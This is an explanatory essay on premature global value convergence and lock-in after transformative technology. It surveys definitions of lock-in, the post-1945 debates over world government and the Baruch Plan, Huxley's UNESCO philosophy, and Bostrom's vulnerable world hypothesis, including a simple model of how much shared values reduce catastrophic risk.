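# Premature global value convergence and lock-in after a dangerous new technology

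## What do value convergence and lock-in mean?

Value convergence is the process by which different societies come to hold the same moral and political values, whether freely or under pressure. Lock-in is an event that greatly narrows the range of forms some feature of the long-run future can take. Both terms are used in ethics and long-term strategy, including in a dispute over transformative technology, meaning technology that changes society on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or that gives people the power to destroy it. Some writers have argued that people who hold such a technology must become more alike to survive it. Others fear that values adopted in a hurry would become permanent, including any mistakes in them.

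The claim that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period underlies the dispute. The philosopher Toby Ord (2020) argues in *The Precipice* that technology has for the first time given humanity the capacity to destroy itself, while its wisdom has grown only unsteadily. He puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (the permanent destruction of humanity's potential) in the next hundred years at one in six, according to the review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. This figure is his considered judgement, not a measured frequency.

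### A case, and four things that could become uniform

Suppose that a cheap laboratory kit lets any dozen people make a pathogen that kills millions. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis describes the general predicament, in which some technology makes devastation likely unless policing and governance grow much stronger.) A coalition of states proposes that, until the danger passes, every child should follow the same curriculum, every country should teach one public ethic, and one set of courts, ministries and inspectorates should replace the national ones. The coalition argues that a world brought up on a single ethic would produce fewer people who want to kill millions. Opponents reply that frightened officials would write the curriculum in a year or two, and that the measures would have no end date, since nobody can un-invent the kit.

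The proposal bundles together four layers of social life:

- Rules of conduct: what people may do. Nobody makes the pathogen, and nobody buys the kit without a licence.
- Institutions: the bodies that make, interpret and enforce rules.
- Factual beliefs: what people take to be true, for instance about how the pathogen spreads or whether the inspectors have missed a laboratory.
- Values: what people hold to be good, right or worth a sacrifice.

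The case for uniformity is strongest for the rule banning the technology, because a single exception can kill millions. If a ban covers nine-tenths of the world, any group that can move to the remaining tenth can avoid it. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), observe that many groups would agree that some outcomes must never happen, and might therefore want a permanent ban on weapons that could bring down civilisation.

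The case for a ban implies much less about the other layers. A ban needs inspectors who can enter any laboratory, and it may need a common court to settle disputes about what they find, but it does not need one marriage law or one parliament. People have to trust the inspectors' reports and agree roughly on how the pathogen spreads, but they can still disagree about nearly everything else. To justify a single public ethic, the coalition must also show either that people with different values will not keep the same rule or that the new ethic would leave hardly anyone willing to break the rule. Both are claims about how people behave, and the case for the ban does not support either.

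*The Advantages of Moral Diversity*, an article in Social Philosophy and Policy, is relevant to the claim that people with different values will not keep the same rule. It grants that unchecked ethical diversity can end in chaos and conflict, but holds that communities limit this danger by stating general principles and developing the virtues of acting on them. People can interpret those principles differently, so long as the principles shape their habits and institutions. This describes well how neighbours with different religions keep the peace. It is less reassuring about the pathogen, because a community can absorb an occasional failure of habit, while the coalition worries that a single failure with this technology could cause a disaster.

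Shared values are also no substitute for rules. Ord recounts an incident on the Soviet submarine B-59 on 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis. An American warship was dropping depth charges to force the submarine to the surface. Its captain, out of radio contact and unsure whether war had begun, ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer consented. On any of the other three submarines in the group, those two men could have launched. But B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, whose consent was also required, and he refused. All three officers served the same state and presumably professed much the same public creed. Ord tells the story to show how much depended on luck, and one episode settles nothing about schooling. Still, the captain gave the order despite the officers' common ideology, and the extra consent requirement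 allowed Arkhipov to prevent the launch.

### How people come to agree

Societies can come to share values through free agreement, social pressure or force. In the case above, parliaments might adopt the public ethic after an open debate in which they could have rejected it, employers and trading partners might shun those who reject it, or police might close the schools that teach something else. Homogenisation means convergence in values, beliefs, culture or institutions that results from policy, pressure or force. Convergence is the wider term, which also covers free agreement.

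History has many examples of values converging by force. William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes on the long-term future, gives some in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). Pope Innocent III's crusade of 1209 to 1229 against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Elizabeth I's Act of Uniformity outlawed the Catholic Mass and penalised people for staying away from Anglican services. A government can see who is in church but not what they believe, so a law like Elizabeth's changes conduct at once and values slowly, if at all. The crusade changed the distribution of values by killing people who held Cathar beliefs.

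Values can also spread without anyone changing their mind. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill describes cultures that spread because people move into them, because they cope better with a new environment, or because their populations grow faster (quoted in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias).

How countries come to share values affects what their agreement is evidence of. Ord notes that an idea's truth is only one contributor to its ability to spread and stick, and that truth contributes more where people encourage rigorous debate. If a hundred countries reach the same ethic after arguing freely about it, their agreement is some reason to think well of the ethic, but agreement reached because dissenters lose their posts mostly reflects people's wish to keep their own.

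Some authors use "convergence" to mean convergence on the correct values. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, for example, discusses a form of convergence in which people become motivated to promote the good as such, whatever it turns out to be. In the plain sense, value convergence means only that everyone comes to hold the same values, even if those values are wrong.

### Three accounts of lock-in

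Ord connects lock-in to the loss of humanity's potential, which he describes as getting stuck in a bad set of futures. He sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilisation (unrecoverable collapse), or a civilisation that survives in a terrible form (unrecoverable dystopia). In a phrase that Finnveden and his co-authors quote, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future are "almost impossible to change". Similarly, *Value lock-in*, an entry in the online encyclopaedia of the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". Holden Karnofsky puts more weight on duration in *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), where lock-in means that who holds power, or which ideologies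 dominate, stays fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He contrasts this with dynamism, under which such things change over decades, centuries or millennia.

Whether a change is impossible depends on who would be making it. Suppose the coalition builds artificial guardians to enforce its public ethic and designs them to dislike every amendment. The guardians could repeal the ethic tomorrow, but they will never want to. Finnveden and colleagues decline to use Ord's definition because anyone applying it has to specify which entities count and which options each of them has. That is often hard when someone has created the entities to dislike certain changes.

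Their own definition replaces possibility with probability. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if two conditions hold:

- before that time, the eventual form of the feature is notably uncertain;
- after it, the uncertainty is much smaller, in that far fewer outcomes have a non-trivial probability.

The probabilities here are those of an observer far better informed than an ordinary person. Finnveden and colleagues imagine one who has watched millions of civilisations like this one but still treats the weather, or the exact DNA of future people, as random. If the probabilities were an ordinary person's, humanity could "lock in" a feature just by reading a good forecast. Suppose the observer gives each of ten ethics a one-in-ten chance of prevailing a million years from now, but gives one of them a 95 per cent chance once the coalition's founding treaty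 is in force. The treaty was then a lock-in event, even if no clause forbids amendment. Human extinction would also be a lock-in event, as would the departure of many independent groups into space in different directions, if it made global coordination permanently infeasible.

Global value lock-in is the special case that concerns powerful actors. Before lock-in, these actors might end up adopting many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt a value from outside it. Lock-in can end before the civilisation does, but it must last at least millions of years and substantially affect how good the long-run future is. A public ethic that the world dropped after two centuries would therefore not count, however oppressive it was.

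Finnveden and colleagues admit that their definition has a drawback, which is that it does not distinguish a rash decision to fix one person's current best guess about society from the settled view of a society that has reflected so much that it is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to doing so. Both reduce the uncertainty, so calling something lock-in in this sense is not yet a criticism. Finnveden and colleagues think that some stability could be good, for example in protecting basic human rights. Anyone who objects to a particular lock-in has to say what was wrong with the values or with the way people settled on them.

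MacAskill reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He points out that defining lock-in as a state nobody can escape excludes rulers who could change course but will keep shaping society in one way indefinitely, although they are among the central cases the term should cover. He also considers calling any state locked in if it will probably persist. This definition is too broad if read loosely. A note in *Better Futures*, the Forethought essay series that includes his piece, gives the example of a pleasant common-sense utopia that lasts for thousands of years. The definition also excludes a society trapped forever in a cycle of boom and bust if "persist" is read strictly.

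MacAskill calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows. But nothing marks exactly where uncertainty becomes "notable" or its reduction "significant", so he treats lock-in as a large amount of something that comes in degrees, which he names persistent path-dependence. An effect qualifies if it meets three conditions:

- it could easily have failed to occur, had history gone differently;
- it will, in expectation, last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that lifetime is long;
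- it changes, in expectation, the value of the future even in the very distant future.

His example is whether the United States or China becomes the dominant power after aligned superintelligence is created, meaning AI that is far more capable than people and does what its makers intend. In either case the form of government might later change dramatically, so no particular state of society has to persist. Even so, which country dominates could change the expected value of the long run.

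These conditions partly fix the drawback that Finnveden and colleagues concede. If societies that reflected carefully would all have reached a certain value from many different starting points, its adoption could not easily have gone differently, so it fails the contingency requirement. A curriculum that one committee wrote in a panic easily meets that requirement. The fix is only partial because a society might reflect with great care and still reach a conclusion that a slightly different, equally careful society would have rejected.

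### What makes convergence premature

Premature convergence means settling on shared values before there has been enough time, freedom and evidence to find out whether they are mistaken. The coalition's curriculum could fall short on all three. Its writers have two years, and teachers who criticise the draft may lose their jobs. Once every country has adopted the ethic, no society will remain that lives by another one and might show what the common ethic gets wrong. Officials in a hurry could still choose the right values, but they would have little reason to be confident that they had.

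The concept presupposes moral uncertainty, which means having to act without knowing which moral view is correct. The introductory post *Making decisions under moral uncertainty* contrasts the empirical question of how likely a nuclear war would be to cause human extinction with the moral question of whether the wellbeing of future generations matters. MacAskill (2019) reports in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that a number of philosophers have claimed that decisions should take both empirical and moral uncertainty into account.

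The book passages in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* recommend that humanity make as much moral progress as possible before any point of lock-in, ideally during a long reflection, a safe period devoted to working out what is worth valuing. They don't specify how much time is enough. The advice is easiest to follow if people can see the point of lock-in coming, and they may not be able to. Finnveden and colleagues describe a group that begins by making society stable in other respects and becomes surer of its values over hundreds of years, so a large departure from those values grows steadily less likely and no single date marks when they became fixed.

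### Convergence without lock-in, and the reverse

Values can become locked in without converging. MacAskill describes "defence-dominance", in which holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. If that condition lasted indefinitely, dozens of states with incompatible values could each keep their territory permanently. Each state might also make its own constitution permanent. The states' public ethics would then differ as much as they do today, but would be very unlikely to change.

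A world with uniform values can also stay open to change. Finnveden and colleagues think it is plausibly good for an institution to resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. The coalition could in principle write its public ethic this way by including a standing procedure for revising it and legal protection for people who argue against it. MacAskill grants that even a global dictatorship would not make one future certain, because the dictator might later cede power or reflect at length on his values, but MacAskill does not expect this. Moral progress often depends on open debate, where people face social pressure to justify their views to opponents, and a dictator could avoid that pressure.

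Value convergence and lock-in are logically independent but probably linked in practice. According to the book passages in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, values that the whole world shared would face far fewer forces pushing them to change. MacAskill also argues that institutions covering the whole world could last longer because they lack outside competition.

Some evidence from a narrower setting suggests that convergence can be seen before lock-in. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) examines feedback loops between people and large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, and defines lock-in as the entrenchment of confident false beliefs across a population. In its simulations, diversity visibly falls before the loop ends in lock-in. The researchers also found that conceptual diversity fell in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, at points that coincided with the release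 of new model versions, which they regard as partial support for their hypothesis. A loss of diversity in chat records is very different from a world settling its values for millions of years, but if the same order held for values, people could notice convergence while they still had time to prevent lock-in.

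## What happened when this was argued after the atomic bomb?

The one real precedent for this argument comes from the years just after 1945. The United States had destroyed two Japanese cities with atomic bombs, and few scientists expected its monopoly to last. Several of the best-known thinkers of the day concluded that humanity would have to unite to survive. Most of them meant political unity, with one authority controlling the weapons. The biologist Julian Huxley went further and wanted the world to share one outlook.

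### One government for the bomb

Albert Einstein began campaigning for a world government within weeks. In September 1945 he told an interviewer that nothing else could save civilisation, according to Teaching Social Studies' *Albert Einstein and the Problem of War*. In an Atlantic Monthly article that autumn, which Time reported was ghost-written by Raymond Swing, he proposed giving the secret of the bomb to a world government founded by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. He warned, in remarks carried by the Evening Post's *World Government* (1945), that if a world government was not created by agreement, it would come through a war that left one power dominating the world.

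In 1947, Einstein sent the United Nations a detailed scheme in an open letter, which appears in The Mahurangi Magazine's *To the General Assembly of the United Nations* (1947). He asked for the General Assembly to have authority over the Security Council, where five great powers held vetoes, and for voters, not governments, to choose the delegates. If the Soviet Union refused to join after every effort at persuasion, the other nations should form a "partial world Government" covering at least two-thirds of the world's major industrial and economic areas, as Open Culture's *When Albert Einstein Championed the Creation of a One World Government (1945)* (2017) recounts. Nonmembers would still be able to join later.

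In a 1947 passage that The Dish's *Einstein Writes* (2008) reprints, Einstein said that he would let states join the union but forbid them to leave, and he accepted that this created a risk of civil war. The reason for the rule is clear enough, since a state that left could then build bombs. But the rule was also a deliberate attempt to make the institution permanent, and Einstein included it in the design from the start.

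Bertrand Russell was readier to use force. In an article of October 1945 he proposed that the United States lead a confederation and press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet government still refused after being given time to think, he wrote, the conditions for a justifiable war would exist, and a casus belli "would not be difficult to find". The philosopher David Blitz quotes the passage in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* and sets it beside Russell's fuller statement of 1946, "The Atomic Bomb and the Prevention of War". According to BRACERS, the catalogue of Russell's correspondence, five American periodicals rejected that essay before the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists printed it on 1 October 1946.

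In Blitz's reconstruction, Russell argued that appeals to humanity's better nature do not restrain states for long. Only a world authority with the most modern weapons could do that, and its powers should be limited to international security. The United States had to lead, he argued, because American isolation had encouraged Hitler and would now encourage Stalin. Appeasing the Soviet Union would also lead to war, because concessions would invite larger demands until one was intolerable. Russell concluded that the West should threaten war to make the Soviet Union accept international control.

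Scholars still dispute whether this amounted to advocating preventive war. Perkins (1994) counts it as a conditional form of advocacy, while Blitz holds that Russell publicly proposed only a threat, whose purpose was to avoid a war. According to a chronology by the Bertrand Russell Research Centre, Russell wrote to a friend on 1 September 1945 that preventive war was the only way to save the world, but that he would never advocate it. A threat works only if the other side believes it, and a government that makes a believable threat may have to carry it out. On either reading, then, Russell was accepting some risk of an atomic war soon to avoid a worse one later.

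The case also depended on treating Stalin's government as a second Nazi Germany. The American diplomat George Kennan thought Soviet leaders were in no hurry, because their doctrine was that communism would eventually win. He also thought public threats could push them into a position they could not retreat from. He recommended patient containment, which required no world authority. Blitz finds no sign that Russell ever answered him.

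### The Baruch Plan

Only one of these schemes became a government's formal offer. Bernard Baruch, the American representative, presented it to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity, from uranium supplies to the plants that made bomb material, and it would license and inspect the rest. It alone could do research on atomic explosives, so that it would always know enough to recognise cheating. States that broke the rules would face swift punishment, and no great power could use its veto to protect a violator.

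The plan asked for very little uniformity outside atomic control. In his 1946 speech (*The Baruch Plan*, Atomic Archive), Baruch said there should otherwise be as little interference as possible with countries' economic plans and internal arrangements. A communist state and a capitalist one could both have joined without changing their schools, churches or systems of property. In the terms of the pathogen case, Baruch wanted a rule, an institution to enforce it and shared facts about uranium, but no common ethic.

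The Baruch Plan failed nonetheless, chiefly over the order of the steps and over punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system of control was working, while the Soviet Union wanted a ban first. Atomic Archive's *The Beginnings of the Cold War* explains that the American order would have made the Soviet Union halt its own programme while the United States kept a decisive lead. Under the Soviet order, the Americans would have disarmed before any inspector could tell whether the Soviet Union was building bombs in secret. Carnegie Endowment's *The Quick and the Dead* (2005) reports that Baruch's insistence on automatic punishment went beyond the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the State Department study behind the plan. An American nuclear test on 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, probably made agreement harder.

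Accounts of the vote differ, partly because the commission voted twice. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved by U.N. Commission* (1946) reported that the commission approved the plan in principle on 20 December 1946 and that the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, withdrew from the discussion. The commission then adopted its full report by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. A cable that the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) sent home that evening dates this second vote to 30 December. The American official history published by OSTI, the US energy department's information office, gives 31 December, the date of the letter that sent the report to the Security Council.

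A press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* calls the veto over punishments the only major disagreement. The Australian cable suggests a wider gap. Gromyko objected to the provisions on the veto, to an authority outside the Security Council's system, and to any plan that did not begin with a ban. These objections remained in June 1948, when Dmitry Manuilsky, representing Soviet Ukraine, told the Security Council that it was absurd to control raw materials first. He compared this to Chicago trying to stop the slaughter of cattle by first regulating the ore for butchers' knives, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-Fifth Meeting* (1948). The Soviet Union vetoed the American resolution that day.

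Better drafting might not have saved the Baruch Plan. Papers from Stalin's files in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or desirable. The delegates were arguing about who would have to trust whom, and for how long. Huxley thought that their distrust came from rival philosophies of life.

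### One outlook for the world

UNESCO, the United Nations' educational, scientific and cultural organisation, adopted its constitution on 16 November 1945. The constitution opens by stating that wars begin in the minds of men, so people must build the defences of peace there. Huxley led the commission that prepared the organisation and then became its first Director-General, as the UK National Commission for UNESCO notes. He wrote a philosophy for UNESCO between the two roles.

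Huxley (1946) argued in *UNESCO Its Purpose and Its Philosophy* that human beings now evolve mainly through ideas that each generation adds to and passes on, and only slightly through their genes. He concluded that a single pool of ideas shared by all mankind must produce faster progress than several separate or hostile pools. He thought world government would be the surest way to create that pool, but it was a remote ideal and outside UNESCO's powers. Unifying "the things of the mind" could come first and help prepare for world government.

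Huxley saw hundreds of millions of people gathering around two opposing philosophies, which he called individualism and collectivism, among other names. He thought another war would set progress back by centuries, so UNESCO's overriding aim had to be to reconcile the two before war broke out. He defined its task as helping "the emergence of a single world culture", which he expected would eventually include a common outlook and a common set of purposes. The press, radio and cinema would spread it. Governments had learned techniques of persuasion during the Second World War, and he wanted UNESCO to use them for peace, if necessary as Lenin had envisaged, to overcome the resistance of millions to change he considered desirable.

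Huxley did not want complete uniformity. He ruled out basing UNESCO on any one religion, or on capitalism or Marxism, and he wanted a doctrine that could develop rather than a fixed dogma. He valued the variety of the world's art, and he considered preserving human genetic variety to be of the greatest importance.

Huxley's central inference is convincing for science, where a result from one laboratory is useful in all the others, but much weaker for values. He observed that most lines of evolution specialise until they reach a dead end, and he counted as progress only the changes that leave room for more. If life had consisted of one line, progress would have stopped at the first dead end. Much the same could happen to a single moral tradition. Huxley's safeguard was that the common philosophy would remain flexible, but he also called it a "mass creed" and meant to spread it by propaganda,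 which is a poor way to keep people willing to revise their beliefs.

The pamphlet contains an example of an error that premature convergence might have entrenched. Huxley wrote that deliberate eugenic measures could certainly improve humanity's inherited mental powers. Many educated people in 1946 agreed with him, and far fewer would now. Had his philosophy become the common outlook, schools across the world might have taught eugenics as part of it, with no rival tradition of comparable standing from which people could object.

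UNESCO's members did not accept the offer. The executive committee of the preparatory commission let the essay circulate only as a signed statement of Huxley's personal views. According to a catalogue note on *A Planetary Utopia* (1991), a set of later extracts, UNESCO refused to publish the essay, but the pamphlet carries the commission's imprint, so UNESCO presumably refused to endorse it. At the first General Conference, in Paris late in 1946, the Yugoslav observer attacked the idea of an official philosophy. The Soviet Union did not join UNESCO until 1954, so one of the two sides Huxley hoped to reconcile was absent.

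### Who objected, and why

The anthropologist Melville Herskovits raised a more principled objection. In 1947 UNESCO surveyed scholars about human rights to help the United Nations commission that was drafting a universal declaration. Herskovits replied with a "Statement on Human Rights", which American Anthropologist published that December. He argued that supposedly universal rights encoded European and American ideas about the individual and private property and would end up serving imperial purposes. He instead defended the survival of colonised peoples and minorities as groups with their own cultures.

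The journal printed this text in the name of the American Anthropological Association's executive board, but the association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* says that Herskovits wrote it in a personal capacity and that it only later came to look like official policy. In 1999 the association's members voted for a declaration that took a radically different position and committed anthropologists to protecting human rights.

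Herskovits was right that the peoples of Africa and Asia who were still under colonial rule had little say in what the United Nations declared universal. His remedy, treating all standards as relative to a culture, was harder to defend. It makes the duty to respect other cultures relative too, and its defenders have little to say to a persecuted minority whose persecutors cite tradition. The reversal of 1999 suggests that many anthropologists also came to doubt it. The profession had changed its mind about a basic moral question after fifty years, which might have been harder if the world had already settled on one outlook.

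The political philosopher Hannah Arendt raised a different worry in "Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?", a 1957 essay about her former teacher. She observed that technology had given all peoples a common present and the bomb had given them a common fear. She called the resulting bond "negative solidarity". People feel answerable for events all over the planet but have no power over them, and they usually respond with apathy, isolationist nationalism or rage at everyone in authority. She argued that solidarity becomes positive only when it comes with political responsibility.

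Arendt did not think a world state would supply the missing part. She argued that a single sovereign with a monopoly on violence would end politics as people know it, because politics depends on plurality and on powers that limit one another. Like Jaspers, she preferred a worldwide federation and a slow effort by different traditions to understand each other while remaining distinct. Her argument is a strong reply to anyone who expects fear to produce a shared ethic, but a weaker one to Baruch, who needed only enough common fear for governments to sign and enforce one treaty.

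### What governments adopted instead

The General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948, by 48 votes to none. The Soviet Union and five other communist members abstained, along with Saudi Arabia and South Africa. Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher who took part in UNESCO's inquiry, told a story in which someone at a UNESCO meeting was astonished that champions of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. The champions replied that they agreed about the rights on condition that nobody asked them why.

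This is narrow agreement, in which parties accept the same rules of conduct for different reasons. The story comes from UNESCO's discussions rather than from the commission that wrote the Declaration, so it is better evidence that such agreement can happen than of how the text was written. The Declaration was also easy to accept partly because it was not a binding treaty, and governments that voted for it faced no inspectors or automatic punishment. Baruch, by contrast, had asked the same governments to hand over their most dangerous industry.

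By then, the advocates of unity were asking for less. Einstein's goal in *Arms Can Bring No Security* (1950) had become a "restricted world government", with cooperation based first on trust and only second on courts and police. Russell gave up his threats once both superpowers had hydrogen bombs, and looked to neutral countries to mediate. *The Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (Pugwash, 1955) tells readers to remember their humanity and forget the rest, but its formal resolution urges governments only to settle their disputes peacefully.

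States later agreed to international control of atomic energy piece by piece. In December 1954 the General Assembly voted unanimously for an international agency to promote peaceful atomic energy. Physics Today reported that the Soviet bloc voted in favour even though it had failed to get the agency placed under the Security Council. Gromyko had raised much the same objection to the 1946 report, but this agency would not take away anyone's bombs. A 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections, while five states kept theirs and promised to negotiate about disarmament.

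None of these agreements required the signatories to think alike, and both treaties let a member withdraw on three months' notice, which Einstein had wanted to forbid. North Korea showed the danger of allowing withdrawal when it announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb three years later. A treaty that members can leave is much less likely to become a permanent mistake, but it also protects people less well.

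### How much the precedent proves

Advocates of unity expected the world to unite or be destroyed. Neither has happened in some eighty years, but that is weaker evidence against them than it seems. If the chance of an all-out nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for eighty years (0.99^80). At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been about 92 per cent. Eighty years without such a war therefore favours the lower figure over the higher one by only about two to one.

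The evidence may be weaker still, because people can look back only on dangers that somebody survived. This matters most for a war that would have killed everyone, and less for one that would have left survivors. Near misses are more informative, since they show how close the system came to failing. Examples include Arkhipov's refusal aboard B-59 in 1962 and an incident in September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. The risk was probably higher than the record suggests, because avoiding war depended on such men being on duty.

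No one tried the rejected proposals, so we don't know whether they would have worked. The international authority Baruch proposed might have prevented the arms race, or it might have collapsed the first time it had to punish a great power, since that would have meant war. The record is better evidence of whether states will agree to unite. In 1946, the mutual distrust that made atomic weapons so dangerous also made each side unwilling to give up its protection first. Anyone who proposes unity as the answer to a new danger has to explain how the parties would overcome that unwillingness. Russell proposed to overcome it by threatening war.

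The bomb was also comparatively easy to control. Making one took rare materials and large plants, and Baruch estimated that another country might need several years to build one from scratch. A few governments could watch and deter one another, but that would protect people much less from a cheap laboratory kit that any dozen people could use.

Huxley wrote that if the two great philosophies hardened into dogmas and rigid social systems, they would undoubtedly become impossible to reconcile without armed conflict. They did harden, and the superpowers' rivalry fed wars in Korea, Vietnam and elsewhere that killed millions, but the two never fought the all-out war he feared. The Soviet system ended in 1991, largely through changes from within. Luck also contributed to this outcome, which came about without a world government or common creed.

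## How much safety would shared values buy?

Only a few states can produce the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that an atomic bomb needs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a world where anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. The American government might have closed physics departments to keep the method secret, but employees would have leaked it or scientists abroad would have discovered it. The government might then have confiscated glass and batteries. Some people would have hidden theirs, including extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen.

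A society could survive such an invention if nobody in it wanted to use it. The coalition in the pathogen case hopes its single public ethic will achieve something similar. Bostrom's paper gives rough estimates of how much protection a change of motives could provide.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, or anything equally bad. The default condition has three features:

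- Weak preventive policing: states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing illegal things, even things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Weak global governance: no dependable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motives: many actors pursue money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

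Bostrom regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis: humanity is extremely unlikely to acquire capabilities that make its destruction nearly inevitable, even with policing and governance as weak as they are now. Nielsen also takes the possibility of a vulnerable world seriously, and he describes a planet whose inhabitants would not know they were in danger. Its air is carbon dioxide, which smothers ordinary fires, and its sands are grains of magnesium thinly coated in oxide. Fire would be almost unknown there until chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark. After that, one blaze could cross the planet, because burning magnesium is hot enough to draw oxygen out of carbon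 dioxide. The example shows that a civilisation could be vulnerable without knowing it, but it does not show how likely ours is to be vulnerable.

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, is more sceptical. It objects that nobody has produced a data series showing small groups becoming steadily more destructive, whether with guns, germs or computer hacking. It cites the researcher Anders Sandberg, who reported in 2018 that he had found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. This is a fair objection to the claim that the world was already growing more vulnerable by 2018, but a weaker one to the hypothesis itself, which concerns a discovery that would break the earlier trend, as the atomic bomb did for states.

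Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1, "easy nukes": a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. The pathogen kit could belong here.
- Type-2a, "safe first strike": a few powerful actors, usually states, are able to devastate civilisation and have incentives to do so.
- Type-2b, "worse global warming": a great many people each gain from an action that does slight damage, and the damage adds up to devastation.
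- Type-0, "surprising strangelets": a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who mean no harm go ahead because they wrongly believe that the benefits outweigh the costs. The name refers to a physics experiment that accidentally converts the Earth into an exotic form of matter.

He then considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He rejects a general halt to invention because permanent stagnation would count as an existential catastrophe. He favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks, but this fails if protection against a weapon is much harder to invent than the weapon.

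### Would-be mass murderers

Changing motives looks unpromising against Type-1 dangers. In the worst of them, one person anywhere could cause the catastrophe, so persuading everyone else would achieve nothing. Bostrom estimates that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people willing to carry out such an attack, would plausibly cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how destructive the technology would be. If it lets an average person kill a million people, it may be about as likely to let them kill ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. The number of attackers needed could therefore be anything from one to many thousands, and halving the number of willing attackers would matter only in a small part of that range.

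Bostrom gives no formula, but a simple model produces the same figures. Let R be the number of would-be attackers, all of whom succeed if they try, and let N be the unknown number it takes to devastate civilisation. Suppose that N lies between 1 and some ceiling K, which is larger than R, and that its distribution is log-uniform. This means that N is as likely to fall between 1 and 10 as between 10 and 100 or between 100 and 1,000. Devastation follows if N is no larger than R, so:

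risk = ln R / ln K

Halving R lowers the risk to (ln R − ln 2) / ln K. The risk therefore falls by a fraction ln 2 / ln R of its original value, whatever the ceiling. This is a 10 per cent reduction with 1,000 would-be attackers and 5 per cent with a million.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual, which makes at least 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. Starting from 8,000, the model gives these results:

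| Would-be attackers left | Share of the risk removed |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 8 per cent |
| 800 | 26 per cent |
| 80 | 51 per cent |
| 8 | 77 per cent |

To halve the risk, a campaign would have to change the minds of about 99 in every 100 would-be mass murderers. No school curriculum has had that success rate, and would-be mass murderers are presumably the people least open to persuasion.

The effect can be even smaller. Suppose that each release of the pathogen kills ten million people and takes a group of twelve to carry out. Reaching Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity would take about 120 releases, and so 1,440 people. If 8,000 people were willing to take part and able to find one another, a campaign that converted half of them would still leave 4,000, more than enough to reach the threshold.

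Shared values help more when the technology is hard to use, because most would-be attackers will fail. Suppose that one release is enough to devastate civilisation, but each of the 8,000 would-be attackers has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of managing it each year. The yearly risk is then 7.7 per cent. Halving their number to 4,000 roughly halves the risk, to 3.9 per cent, and lengthens the average wait for a disaster from about 12 years to 25. Over a century, however, the chance of at least one release falls only from almost 100 per cent to 98. Under these assumptions, having fewer would-be attackers would delay disaster, and survival would depend on how people used the extra time, for example to develop a vaccine.

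The astronomer Milan Ćirković also sees value in buying time. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he points out that membership of the apocalyptic residual can change, so policy should consider what makes someone join it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. He proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of would-be destroyers. If he is right, heavy surveillance and policing could start a vicious circle by creating more of the people they are meant to stop.

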